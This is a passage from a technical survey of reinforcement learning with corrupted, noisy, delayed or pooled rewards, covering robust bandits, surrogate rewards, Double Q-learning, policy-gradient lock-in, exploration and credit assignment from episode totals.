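Q-learning settled on the corrupt tile. The quantilizing agents did much better on average, but their results varied widely between runs because each run depends on a single random draw. The theory's recommended threshold of 0.8 was nearly useless when there was only one goal tile. The theory's guarantee doesn't apply to the grid because it assumes that high rewards are common, which they aren't there. According to the paper, the version of the agent for tasks where it cannot stay in one state is unsuitable for practical use.

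### An adversary with a limited budget

A corrupt state always gives a false reading. Another line of work allows arbitrary errors but limits their total. In *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions*, Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018) studied one-step choices in which an adversary can alter the rewards before the agent sees them. The adversary's budget, B, is the sum over all rounds of the largest change it makes to any reward in each round.

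An agent that knows B can allow for the worst case, because after n tries of an action the adversary can have moved its average by at most B/n. The agent adds this amount to its usual margin of error and discards an action only if it still looks worse than another after allowing for the wider margins. A fixed budget shifts the average less as the number of tries grows, so more data helps here, unlike in the shower example. Discarding an action that is worse by Δ takes on the order of ln(T/δ)/Δ² + B/Δ tries over T rounds, where δ is again the acceptable error probability. Each try adds Δ to the regret, so regret is on the order of ln(T/δ)/Δ + B.

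Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme proved that no method that performs near-optimally on clean rewards can avoid linear growth with B. In the two-action example, an adversary can turn enough of the better action's successes into failures to bring its success rate down to 0.5, using an average of 0.2 of its budget per round. With a budget of 100, it can hide the difference for about 500 rounds. An agent that picks each action half the time loses 0.1 per round, or 50 in all.

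The main algorithm does not need B as an input. It runs several copies of the elimination procedure and assigns each round to one of them at random, with each copy receiving about half as many rounds as the one before. A copy that receives one round in B is exposed to only about one unit of corruption, so its conclusions are reliable. When a copy discards an action, all the copies that receive more rounds discard it too. However, the reliable copy learns about B times more slowly, so B now multiplies the ordinary logarithmic regret instead of being added to it, as before.

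*Corruption-Robust Exploration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz, Slivkins and Sun, 2019) extended the approach to episodic tasks, with an adversary that can tamper with transitions as well as rewards. *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2022) then made the effect of corruption on regret additive again, without requiring knowledge of B. Apart from logarithmic factors and factors that depend on the size of the task, the regret over T episodes is on the order of min(1/Δ, √T) + B, where Δ is the gap between the best and second-best policies.

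These results are better suited to an attack or a temporary fault than to persistent errors. A verifier that errs in 10% of cases over a million rounds requires a budget of about 100,000, and the guarantee then allows a loss on the order of 0.1 per round.

### Correcting for known error rates

For errors that never stop, the designer can instead try to undo their average effect. Wang and colleagues replace each observed reward with a *surrogate reward* whose expected value equals the true reward. Let x₁ be the replacement for an observed 1 and x₀ the replacement for an observed 0. A true success should average 1 and a true failure 0:

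(1 − ρ−)x₁ + ρ−x₀ = 1
ρ+x₁ + (1 − ρ+)x₀ = 0

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives J(x₁ − x₀) = 1. Putting this back into the second gives

x₁ = (1 − ρ+)/J and x₀ = −ρ+/J

At ρ+ = ρ− = 0.2, the replacement rewards are 1.33 and −0.33. The average is then 0.8 × 1.33 − 0.2 × 0.33 = 1 for a true success and 0.2 × 1.33 − 0.8 × 0.33 = 0 for a true failure. This corrects the better action's average reward from the observed 0.62 to its true value of 0.7.

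The correction subtracts ρ+ from the observed reward and divides by J, so it divides the variance by J². For the better action:

| ρ+ = ρ− | J | Observed 1 becomes | Observed 0 becomes | Variance of one reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.13 | −0.13 | 0.35 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.33 | −0.33 | 0.65 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 3 | −2 | 6.2 |
| 0.45 | 0.1 | 5.5 | −4.5 | 25 |

In a one-step choice with positive J, the correction doesn't help, because it increases the noise and the gap between the actions' expected rewards by the same factor, so the agent needs as many tries as before. It helps when random errors change which policy is best. If J is negative, dividing by it restores the right order of the actions. If episodes differ in length, subtracting ρ+ removes the unearned reward at each step, and the agent that could finish at once or wander for ten steps first gets an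 expected return of 1 either way.

That last repair needs an accurate estimate of the error rate. If the designer believes that ρ+ is 0.1 when it is really 0.2, and has ρ− right, each useless step still earns (0.2 − 0.1)/0.7 = 0.14 on average. Wandering then has an expected return of 2.43, compared with 1 for finishing.

The method extends to any finite number of reward levels. The designer writes the error probabilities as a confusion matrix M and multiplies the inverse of M by the list of true reward levels to get the surrogate rewards. For the faulty sensor that reports a true 2 as 0 in 60% of cases, the corrected value of an observed 2 is 5, because 0.4 × 5 = 2. The action that always earns 2 then again beats the one that always earns 1. Wang and colleagues proved that Q-learning with surrogate rewards converges to the optimal values for the true rewards under the usual step-size conditions.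 They also allow a separate matrix for each state, which covers some systematic errors. But every matrix must have an inverse. The shower's matrix has none because its reading is 1 whatever the true reward, which makes ρ+ = 1, ρ− = 0 and J = 0.

### Estimating the rates, and the tests

Designers seldom know the error rates, so Wang and colleagues estimate them by majority vote. For each action in each state, the agent stores the observed rewards and treats the most common value as the true one. It then estimates the matrix of error rates from how often the observed rewards differ from these values, pooled over all states and actions.

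This works only if an action in a given state always has the same true reward, as the paper states. An action that succeeds 70% of the time under a perfect verifier produces the same readings as an action that always succeeds under a verifier with ρ− = 0.3. The vote would treat all of the first action's real failures as verifier errors.

The tests added artificial errors to standard tasks. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a cart and earns +1 per step for up to 200 steps, and the errors turned some of these rewards into −1. With 30% errors, a deep Q-network, which is Q-learning with a neural network, scored 173.4 without correction, 175.3 after correction with the known error rates and 186.7 with estimated rates. With 70% errors, the scores were 17.2, 185.8 and 189.3. The score of 17.2 makes sense because the average observed reward per step is then −0.4, so the agent does best by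 dropping the pole as soon as possible. The voting rule as described does not explain the high score with estimated rates, because most readings are wrong at 70% and a majority vote should choose the wrong value.

For Atari video games, they trained agents with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm. Because a game screen rarely repeats exactly, they treated each batch of 32 adjacent images as one state for the vote. These are the average scores with 30% errors:

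| Game | Uncorrected | Known rates | Estimated rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 538 | 1,669 | 1,543 |
| Carnival | 920 | 4,220 | 4,094 |
| Phoenix | 2,600 | 4,172 | 2,589 |
| MsPacman | 1,110 | 1,470 | 1,591 |
| Seaquest | 409 | 728 | 262 |

The paper reports overall improvements of 119.8% with known rates and 80.8% with estimated ones. These percentages are based on summed scores, and Carnival alone accounts for about 70% of the gain with estimated rates. In Phoenix and Seaquest, the agent scored lower with estimated rates than with no correction. Unless stated otherwise, each result comes from three training runs, so the smaller differences are weak evidence.

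### Predicting the true reward from the situation

A surrogate reward depends only on the observed reward, not on other information available to the agent, such as the rewards it observed in similar situations. Chen, Zhu and Perrault use this information in *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards*.

Their model of the errors handles continuous rewards by dividing the range into equal intervals. An error moves a reward by a whole number of intervals. With three intervals of length 1, a true reward of 0.4 may appear as 1.4 or 2.4. A confusion matrix gives the probability of each move. Errors can be quite different from one interval to another, so the model includes cases like the faulty sensor, where errors change which policy appears best.

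The *distributional reward critic* is a neural network that takes the state, the action and the next state, and predicts how likely the observed reward is to fall in each interval. The method treats the most likely interval as the true one and shifts the observed reward into it. For example, if the observed reward is 2.4 but the critic's most likely interval is the lowest, the method subtracts 2 and recovers 0.4 exactly. The agent then trains on the corrected rewards. A more general version also estimates the range of rewards and the number of intervals. It trains several critics with different numbers of intervals and looks for the point where adding intervals stops raising their prediction error.

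Exact recovery therefore requires the correct interval to be the most common reading in every situation. For a 0-or-1 reward, both error rates must be below one half, which is stricter than requiring J to be positive. With the verifier that misses 70% of good results and passes 10% of bad ones, J is still 0.2, but the critic would turn every verdict into a failure and erase the difference between the actions. It would also turn every true 2 from the faulty sensor into a 0. Surrogate rewards correct that error if the rates are known. Random rewards cause a similar problem unless the next state reveals the outcome. An action that earns 3 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise has a mean reward of 1.2, but its most common reward is 0, so the critic would rank it below an action that always earns 1.

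The main tests covered 48 settings, which combined four simulated robots, three numbers of intervals and four error rates, with 50 training runs per setting. The critic and the general version each achieved the best score, or came within 5% of it, in 44 settings, compared with 11 for the strongest rival. The scores for HalfCheetah, a running robot, show in which settings the critic does better. "Reward estimation" is an older method that predicts the average observed reward.

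| Method | 6 intervals, 10% errors | 6 intervals, 70% errors | 16 intervals, 70% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, uncorrected | 2,535 | −99 | 165 |
| Reward estimation | 2,736 | −152 | 164 |
| Surrogate rewards, known rates | 1,645 | −139 | 184 |
| Reward critic | 2,397 | −3 | 2,249 |
| General version | 2,514 | 540 | 2,054 |

The critic brought no benefit when errors were few. With 70% errors and 16 intervals, it kept most of the 2,621 that PPO scores on clean rewards. At the same error rate with six intervals, it failed, scoring −3, though its rivals scored lower. The recovery condition probably explains the difference. The correct interval keeps 30% of the readings in both cases. With 16 intervals, the 15 wrong ones average under 5% each, but with six, one of the five wrong ones can easily exceed 30%.

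Surrogate rewards did worse here than in their inventors' tests. Even with the true error rates, they scored well below uncorrected PPO on HalfCheetah at 10% errors. In CartPole at the same error rate, they lowered the score from 394 to 264. An unbiased reward can evidently be too noisy to help. Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons for the robot results: the correction cannot use the situation to reduce noise, and its results depend on a scaling factor that they could not tune without seeing true rewards.

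### What each repair must know

None of these methods gets round the no-free-lunch theorem. Each brings in some knowledge about the errors that the observed rewards alone cannot supply.

| Repair | What the designer must know | A case it cannot handle |
|---|---|---|
| Readings from other states | A safe place to observe from, or a limit on the number of corrupt states | Evaluators who share one mistaken belief |
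| Random choice among good-looking states | Good states far outnumber corrupt ones | A grid with one goal tile and one corrupt tile |
| Elimination with wider margins | The total error is limited, though its size may be unknown | A verifier with a constant error rate |
| Surrogate rewards | The error rates, or that true rewards are fixed and most readings correct | The shower, where J = 0 |
| Distributional reward critic | The correct reading is the commonest in every situation | A sensor that misreports most of the highest rewards |

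## How a learner's own choices turn chance results into lasting mistakes

Even with accurate rewards, bad luck can make an agent settle permanently on the wrong action if the agent chooses which actions to try. In a fixed dataset with 150 tries of each action, a few unlucky early results hardly matter because the later ones outweigh them. An agent that collects its own data may respond to those early results by avoiding the action, so it never gets the later results that would outweigh them.

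### Lock-in and the hot stove effect

Suppose a greedy learner tries each action of the two-action example once, then always takes the action with the higher average reward. With probability 0.15, the better action fails and the worse one succeeds. The better action's average is then 0. The worse action's average may fall, but it can never reach 0 because it includes at least one success. The learner therefore never goes back to the better action, and it loses an average of 0.2 per round. More data makes its estimate for the worse action more precise but doesn't correct its estimate for the better one.

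The full risk of settling on the worse action is higher than 15%. Both first tries also fail with probability 0.15, and a learner that breaks ties by coin toss then switches between the actions until one succeeds and stays with that one. The worse action succeeds first in 42% of these cases, which brings the total to 21%. Some runs that start with two successes also end with the learner stuck on the worse action, which adds to this total. With ρ+ = ρ− = 0.2, random reward errors raise the chance of locking in on the worse action after the first two tries from 15% to 19%.

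Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoids cold ones too. They showed that simply repeating what has worked is enough to produce the dislike of risk and resistance to change that people and organizations often seem to show, and that observers usually attribute to character or culture. This happens because repeating what has worked is biased against options that look worse at first than they are, and risky and novel options are the most likely to look that way.

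The bias against risk can be strong. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, so its expected reward is 0.6. The greedy learner permanently drops the risky action once its failures outnumber its successes, which happens at some point with probability 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds. If the risky action succeeds only half the time, so that both actions have the same expected reward, the learner is certain to drop it eventually. An observer might call this learner risk-averse, although it only compares observed averages.

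The bias can appear even if the learner never abandons an action completely. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the theory to learners that just try an action less often when its estimate is poor.

### Averages that are too low

*Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) proves a general version of this result. The proof assumes that, other things being equal, a higher observed average for an action never makes the agent less likely to choose it. It also assumes that when the agent passes over an action, that action's results don't affect which of the others it chooses. Under these assumptions, the expected value of each action's observed average is at most the action's true mean. The two are equal only if the number of times the agent tries the action doesn't depend on that action's own results.

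The bias appears after only three tries. Suppose one action succeeds with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.5. An agent tries each once, then gives a third try to whichever did better, or to the better action after a tie. If the better action succeeds at first, it always gets the third try, which lowers its average from 1 to an expected 0.85. If it fails at first, it gets the third try only when the other action also fails, which happens half the time, and its average then rises from 0 to an expected 0.35. Because lucky first results are corrected more often than unlucky ones, the better action's expected average is 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.35 = 0.6475 instead of 0.7. The worse action's is 0.4625 instead of 0.5.

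The bias in the best action's estimated value fades if the agent keeps exploring. In simulations with three actions, this bias soon approached zero under a rule that gave extra weight to rarely tried actions, but it levelled off under the greedy rule. With two actions worth 1 and 0.75 and unit noise, the greedy rule's averages were still 0.2 too low after 1,000 rounds.

Nie and colleagues removed nearly all of that bias with a statistical correction that accounts for why the agent made each choice. The correction requires knowing the agent's selection rule and adding some randomness to its choices. A simpler fix is to draw two results at each try, use one to guide later choices and average only the other. The resulting estimates are unbiased but use only half of the data. Both methods correct the estimates, which helps someone reading the results of a clinical trial, but a greedy agent that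 locked in on the wrong action has still used its tries on it.

### Overestimation from taking a maximum

Each action's average tends to be too low, but the action that currently looks best is likely to look better than it is. Auction theorists call this the winner's curse. The highest bidder for an oil field has usually overestimated how much oil is there.

Suppose ten actions are all worth 0, each reward carries normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the agent tries each action ten times. Each action's average reward then has a standard deviation of 1/√10, or 0.32. The highest of ten independent normal values lies 1.54 standard deviations above the mean on average, so the best-looking action has an expected average of about 0.49. This bias comes from picking the highest average, since each average is unbiased by itself when the number of tries is fixed in advance.

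Q-learning's update target, r + γ max Q(s′,b), uses the highest estimated value in the next state. Q-learning uses the same noisy estimates to select the next action and to value it, so errors that make an action look good also inflate the target. The inflated value then spreads to the estimates for earlier states.

*Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) demonstrates this with roulette. The agent can place any of 170 one-dollar bets, nearly all of which lose 5.3 cents on average, or walk away with nothing, which is the correct decision. Every bet leads back to the same table, and the discount factor γ is 0.95. Q-learning ran for 100,000 rounds, updating every action in each round. With a step size of 1/n, its estimated values for the bets were all between $22.63 and $22.67. With the larger step size 1/n^0.8, they were between $9.58 and $9.64.

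The values fall slowly because each bet's target includes 95% of the inflated value of returning to the table. Once the estimates are nearly equal, an update with step size 1/n removes only a fraction 0.05/n of the overestimate, so the overestimate shrinks like n^(−0.05). Halving it means multiplying the number of rounds by about a million. Q-learning still converges here, as the theorem on step sizes guarantees, but too slowly to be practical.

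Van Hasselt's remedy keeps two tables of estimates, A and B, and updates one of them at random after each step. To update A, the agent finds the best-looking next action according to A but takes its value from B:

Q_A(s,a) ← Q_A(s,a) + α [r + γ Q_B(s′,a\*) − Q_A(s,a)], where a\* maximizes Q_A(s′,a)

The update for B swaps the two tables' roles. The tables learn from separate experiences, so a lucky streak that makes an action look good in A doesn't raise its value in B. In the example with ten worthless actions, if the agent chose an action using five tries of each and estimated its value from the other five, the expected estimate would be 0.

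When the actions differ in value, this method underestimates the better action's value on average. Suppose the agent tries each action twice in the two-action example. The higher of the two averages is 0.80 in expectation, above the better action's true value of 0.7. If the agent instead uses one try of each action to choose and the other try to estimate the chosen action's value, it picks the worse action 40% of the time, and the expected estimate is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.62.

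In roulette, double Q-learning converged much faster and showed no significant underestimation. Van Hasselt also tested a small grid in which each step gave −12 or +10 with equal probability and the goal gave +5. Double Q-learning earned much more reward per step than Q-learning, even though after 10,000 steps its estimate of the starting state's value was hardly closer than Q-learning's to the correct 0.36. An agent can choose well with inaccurate values as long as better actions have higher values.

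In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) extended Double Q-learning to neural networks and pointed out that inaccurate value estimates from any source, not only noisy rewards, lead to overestimation. *Double Q-learning for Value-based* (2025) still describes overestimation as pervasive in reinforcement learning.

### Premature commitment in policy gradients

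Policy-gradient methods can also lock onto an action by chance, even though they don't take a maximum over estimated values. If the baseline in REINFORCE is too low, almost every return exceeds it, so the agent becomes more likely to repeat whatever action it happens to try.

Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, showed that an agent can settle on the worse action even when rewards have no noise. One action always gave a reward of 1 and the other 0, and the baseline was −1. A reward of 0 was therefore 1 above the baseline, so every try of the worse action made that action more likely. The agent learned by *natural policy gradient*, a variant that divides each update by the probability of the chosen action and so moves the policy much faster when the agent is almost certain. In 100 runs at each of three step sizes, the agent ended on the worse action in 5% of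 runs at the smallest step size, 14% at the middle one and 22% at the largest.

Researchers usually choose a baseline to reduce the variance of the updates, so Chung and colleagues tested whether variance explained the failures. The variance is quadratic in the baseline, so baselines equally far above and below the minimum-variance value give equal variance. They tried both on a choice between three actions with fixed rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, starting from a policy that took the best action less than 1% of the time. All 15 runs reached the best action when the baseline was 0.5 above the minimum-variance value, but some runs settled on the action with reward 0.7 when it was 0.5 below. Some runs with the minimum-variance baseline appeared to do the same.

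They then proved that in such a problem the minimum-variance baseline leads to the wrong action with positive probability, while another baseline with higher variance always leads to the right one. Any baseline between the two highest rewards works, such as 0.85 here. The best action's reward is then above the baseline and every other action's reward is below it, so each update favours the best action whichever one the agent tries. But to choose such a baseline, the designer must already know roughly how much reward the best action gives.

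### When the updates reach the best action

Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, found that a method can be sure of reaching the best action only if its *committal rate* is at most 1 for every inferior action. The committal rate for an action a describes how quickly the probability left for all other actions, 1 − π(a), shrinks when the agent happens to pick a every time. If that probability shrinks like 1/t^α over t updates, the committal rate is α.

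The probability that the agent picks action a forever is the product of π(a), its probability of picking a, over all updates. If the probability left for other actions is 1/(t + 1) at update t, the product is ½ × ⅔ × ¾ and so on, which tends to zero, so the agent is certain to try another action eventually. If the leftover probability instead starts at one half and halves at each update, the product is ½ × ¾ × ⅞ and so on, which tends to about 0.29, so the agent has a 29% chance of never trying another action.

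Natural policy gradient without a baseline has an infinite committal rate, so it can fail. The ordinary policy gradient has a rate of exactly 1 with a softmax policy, where each action's probability is proportional to e^θ for that action's parameter θ. Its updates shrink as the agent becomes more certain because they include the factor 1 − π(a). Mei and colleagues also proved that if a method commits equally fast to the best action and to some inferior one, and choosing the best action never lowers its probability, then the method cannot both be guaranteed to reach the best action and converge faster than 1/t.

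They suggest this explains why widely used algorithms related to natural policy gradient, including PPO, give such different results from one random seed to another. Running the algorithm several times and keeping the best run helps, provided the designer can tell which run is best. If each run fails independently with probability 0.22, four runs all fail about once in 400 cases.

These proofs assume noise-free rewards. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) describes how, with noise, a good action can get an unlucky reward that falls below the baseline, and the update then moves the policy away from that action. The paper proves that natural policy gradient still reaches the best action with probability 1 if the baseline is the policy's true average reward and the step size shrinks in a prescribed way. But this baseline and step size both depend on the true mean rewards,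 which an agent doesn't know.

The ordinary softmax gradient needs less to reach the best action. Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, proved that it does so with a constant step size, because no action's probability falls faster than 1/t, so the agent tries every action infinitely often. *Small steps no more* (2025) extended this to any constant step size, however large, for bounded noisy rewards when no two actions have the same mean. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) covers policies whose actions share parameters, provided the sharing meets certain conditions. *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) has a matching result in continuous time.

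All four papers study one-step choices, and a guarantee of eventual success gives little indication of how long the agent has to wait. *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) constructs a case where the wait is extremely long. Two actions are nearly tied for best, with a gap of Δ, and a moderate number of others are much worse. As the bad actions lose probability, the two good ones gain it, but chance lets one of them pull ahead. By the time the bad actions have almost no probability, one of the good ones has nearly all of it, and it may be the slightly worse one. Unless the step size is on the order of Δ² or smaller, the expected loss then grows linearly with the number of rounds for a very long time.

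With only two actions, a step size slightly below Δ is enough, or just under 0.2 in the running example. Lattimore's analysis uses a continuous-time approximation, but a companion paper, *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026), proves a similar upper bound on the loss for ordinary updates with a small enough step size. Standard policy gradient can take exponentially long to leave a nearly certain wrong policy. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (2026) proposes an update whose escape time grows only with the logarithm of how unlikely the right action has become.

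### Exploration and what it costs

The general remedy is to keep trying actions that look worse, most simply by picking an action at random in a fixed share of rounds. If the two-action agent does this 10% of the time, it takes the worse action in at least 5% of all rounds and loses at least 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 per round for as long as it runs. Over 10,000 rounds it loses at least 100, while the greedy learner loses an average of at least 425.

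*Optimism* directs the extra tries to the actions the agent knows least about. A standard rule adds a margin to each action's average and takes the action with the highest total:

score = average + √(2 ln t / n)

Here n is the number of tries of that action and t is the number of tries of all actions. Suppose the better action fails on its first try and the worse action succeeds every time. After one try of the better action and five of the worse, the better action's score is 0 + 1.89 = 1.89 and the worse action's is 1 + 0.85 = 1.85, so the agent returns to the better action on the seventh try. An action's margin keeps growing while the agent tries other actions, so one failure can't exclude it permanently.

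An optimistic margin differs from the overestimation in Q-learning, as van Hasselt notes. The margin shrinks as the agent gathers data on an action, but Q-learning still overvalued roulette bets that it had tried 100,000 times.

A classical result by Lai and Robbins implies that any method that works for all success rates must take the worse action about 11.5 × ln T times over T rounds when T is large. That is roughly 106 times in 10,000 rounds, for a loss of about 21.

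Chung and colleagues proved that exploration works for natural policy gradient with any bounded baseline, even when rewards are noisy. The agent draws its actions from a separate policy that gives every action at least a minimum probability, then reweights the results to correct for the difference between the two policies. The minimum may shrink over time, but it must shrink more slowly than 1/√t. Another common method adds a bonus for randomness to the objective, which keeps the policy from becoming nearly certain of any action but also stops it from fully settling on the best one.

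Denrell and March found a similar drawback in human learning. When people adapt more slowly or less precisely, or remember less reliably, they give more chances to options that did badly by chance, but they are also more likely to persist with options that really are bad.

### Bad luck or a changed environment

So far the success rates have stayed fixed. If they can change, a run of failures may be due to chance or to a drop in the success rate. At a success rate of 0.7, the better action fails five times in a row with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, and an agent that takes it 1,000 times should expect one or two runs of at least that length. If the rate has just dropped to 0.3, the probability of five failures in a row is 17%, 69 times as high.

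Whether the agent should conclude that something has changed depends on how common changes are. Five failures raise the probability that a change occurred just before the run from 0.1% to only 6%, or from 5% to 78%. The run is the same in both cases, so the agent needs a longer record or outside knowledge to judge how common changes are.

Choosing a step size involves the same judgement. Suppose the agent has taken the better action 1,000 times when its success rate drops from 0.7 to 0.3. With a step size of 1/n, the estimate takes about another 1,000 tries to fall below the other action's 0.5, compared with about seven for a constant step size of 0.1. However, a constant step size keeps the estimates fluctuating even when the success rates haven't changed.

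When an action the agent has stopped taking gets better, the change is even harder to detect, because the agent collects no data on that action. In a fixed environment, the agent can explore less and less as its estimates improve, but if the environment changes, it has to keep exploring, at a rate that depends on how often changes happen and how much reward it would lose by missing one.

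## What theory proves about delayed and pooled rewards

In the two-action example, each reward arrives right after the action that earned it. In longer tasks, a reward may arrive many steps after the action, or the agent may see only one total for many actions. The agent can then credit the wrong action even though every reward is accurate.

### The cost of crediting an action with the whole return

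The simplest rule credits each action with the return of the whole episode. This is correct on average, but the return includes the noise from every other step. Suppose an episode has 100 steps and each reward carries independent noise with variance 1. At one step, the agent chooses between two actions whose average rewards differ by 0.2, and the choice affects only that step's reward.

The noise has a variance of 1 if the agent sees that step's own reward and 100 if it sees only the return. The number of tries needed grows in proportion to the variance, so the agent needs 100 times as many if it sees only the return. With a normal approximation and a 5% chance of error, that means about 13,500 tries of each action instead of 135.

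When rewards arrive step by step, the agent can leave out those that came before an action, because the action could not have affected them. For an action halfway through the episode, this removes about half of the noise. Subtracting a baseline such as V(s) doesn't help in this example, because the state gives no information about future noise.

### Which effects a total can reveal

Noise only slows learning, but pooling can also hide an action's effect completely. Suppose an agent tends a plant and sees only the plant's total growth at the end of each episode. For simplicity, growth has no noise, and the effects of water and fertilizer add together.

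| Episode | Water | Fertilizer | Growth (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | 5 |
| 2 | yes | yes | 5 |
| 3 | no | no | 0 |
| 4 | yes | no | 4 |

The first three episodes show only that the two effects sum to 5. Water may add 5 and fertilizer nothing, or water may add 7 and fertilizer take away 2. A thousand more episodes like these would not separate the two effects. The fourth episode does, because it changes only one of the two actions. It shows that water adds 4 and fertilizer adds 1.

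This relies on the actions' effects adding up. If fertilizer works only in wet soil, for example, the agent must also try fertilizer alone. With ten actions that the agent can each take or skip, 11 well-chosen episodes are enough if the effects add up, but the agent must try all 1,024 combinations if any of the actions may interact.

Some ambiguity about per-step rewards is harmless. In a two-step task, adding 0.1 to every first-step reward and subtracting 0.1 from every second-step reward leaves every total unchanged, so an agent that sees only totals can't distinguish the original rewards from the altered ones, however many totals it sees. Every policy's return also stays the same, so the agent can find the optimal policy without knowing which rewards are correct.

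Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, give a case where the ambiguity does harm. Both first-step actions lead to the same second state with the same reward, and the agent considers two possible sets of rewards:

| | First step | Second step, action 1 | Second step, action 2 | Total with action 1 | Total with action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
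| Rival explanation | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

As long as the agent takes only action 2 in the second step, both rows fit its data exactly. If it estimates rewards from the totals and then plans as if the estimates were true, it may settle on the rival row. Action 2 then looks better, so the agent gets stuck as the greedy learner did, but without any bad luck. It never tries action 1 and loses 0.01 in every episode.

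The remedy is to choose the reward explanation and the value estimates together, favouring combinations that fit the data and predict a high return. The true row predicts a return of 0.40, so the agent tries action 1, observes a total of 0.40 and rules out the other row.

### Rewards that arrive late and unlabelled

An online shop that changes its adverts often can't tell which advert led to a particular sale. *Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback* (Pike-Burke, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) studies this problem for one-step choices. Each try produces a reward between 0 and 1 that arrives after a random delay. At the end of each round, the agent sees only the sum of the rewards that arrived in that round, without knowing which tries they came from.

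Suppose the agent alternates between the two actions in the running example. If delays vary widely, the rewards that arrive in any round come from both actions in nearly equal shares. Both actions then appear to earn about 0.6.

Taking the same action many times in a row solves most of the problem. Suppose the average delay is 50 rounds, and the agent takes the better action 1,000 times after a long block of the worse one. On average, 50 of the better action's rewards arrive after its block ends, which removes about 50 × 0.7 = 35 from the block's total. Another 50 rewards from the worse action arrive during the block and add about 50 × 0.5 = 25. The total is therefore about 690 instead of 700, so the average is 0.69 instead of 0.7.

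In each phase, the algorithm repeats each remaining action in a single block of consecutive steps, then drops any action whose average reward is below the best average by more than a set tolerance. The tolerance starts at one half and halves after each phase, while the blocks get longer. Between phases, one version of the algorithm repeats a surviving action for a while and discards the results. Late rewards that arrive in the next phase then come mostly from an action that has not been dropped, so its value is probably close to that of the other remaining actions.

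With K actions, T rounds and an average delay of m, the worst-case regret is at most on the order of

√(KT ln K) + K × m

when the delays have a known upper limit that isn't too large compared with T. If the agent knows only the average delay, the second term gains a factor of ln T. If the delays have no limit but a known variance, K times the variance is added. In the basic version, delay adds a fixed cost that doesn't grow with the number of rounds, just as it does when every late reward names its action. Losing the labels therefore costs little in theory, provided the agent knows roughly how long rewards take and the delays follow the same distribution for every action.

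Pike-Burke and colleagues tested this with success rates of 0.5 and 0.6 over 250,000 rounds. As the theory predicts, the regret settled at a constant multiple of that of a method given the labels, but the constants were worse. Exponentially distributed delays averaging 50 rounds have a variance of 2,500, and with these delays the version that accounts for the variance had only just dropped the worse action when the test ended.

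The blocks work because the agent controls when it switches actions. The paper calls the same credit assignment problem hopeless for a passive observer who sees someone else's mixed sequence of actions and has no further information.

### Estimating step rewards from episode totals

In tasks with many steps, the agent can't simply repeat one action. However, different episodes contain different mixtures of actions, and it can compare their totals. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, treat each episode as one equation:

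observed total = Σ n(s,a) × r(s,a) + noise

Here n(s,a) is the known number of times the agent took action a in state s during the episode, and r(s,a) is the unknown average reward for doing so. The agent estimates the rewards by minimizing the sum of squared errors over all past episodes, plus a small penalty for large values. The plant table is a small version of this problem with two unknowns. Because the equation uses actual counts, errors in the agent's model of where actions lead don't distort the reward estimates.

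The agent must also choose episodes that separate the rewards. In the practical version of the algorithm, it adds random noise to its estimates, with more noise where the totals leave more doubt, and a bonus for actions whose consequences it has seldom observed. It then follows the best policy for the altered rewards. With S states, A actions, H steps per episode and N episodes, the regret bounds are as follows, leaving out constants and logarithms and assuming SA ≥ H for the versions that use random noise:

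| What the agent knows and does | Regret |
|---|---|
| Knows where actions lead, explores optimistically | SAH√N |
| Knows where actions lead, explores with random noise | (SA)^1.5 × H√N |
| Must learn where actions lead, explores with random noise and a bonus | S² × A^1.5 × H^1.5 × √N |

All three grow with √N, so the average loss per episode shrinks toward zero. The optimistic version has the lowest bound, but it has to solve an optimization problem that is intractable in general.

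When the agent sees each step's reward, the best achievable worst-case regret is on the order of H√(SAN), even if the agent must learn where actions lead. For a grid with 25 states, five actions and 20 steps, the last bound in the table is about 2,800 times as large. That ratio may reflect the method of proof more than the difficulty of the problem. Efroni and colleagues trace part of it to their use of random noise, and leave open how much a better method could remove.

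REINFORCE can also learn from totals alone, but when good outcomes are hard to find by chance, the number of episodes it needs can grow exponentially with H.

### When totals are nearly as informative as step rewards

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) study how much an agent loses when a fixed dataset records only the total reward for each episode. The loss depends on *coverage*, which is how often the data contain what a new policy would do.

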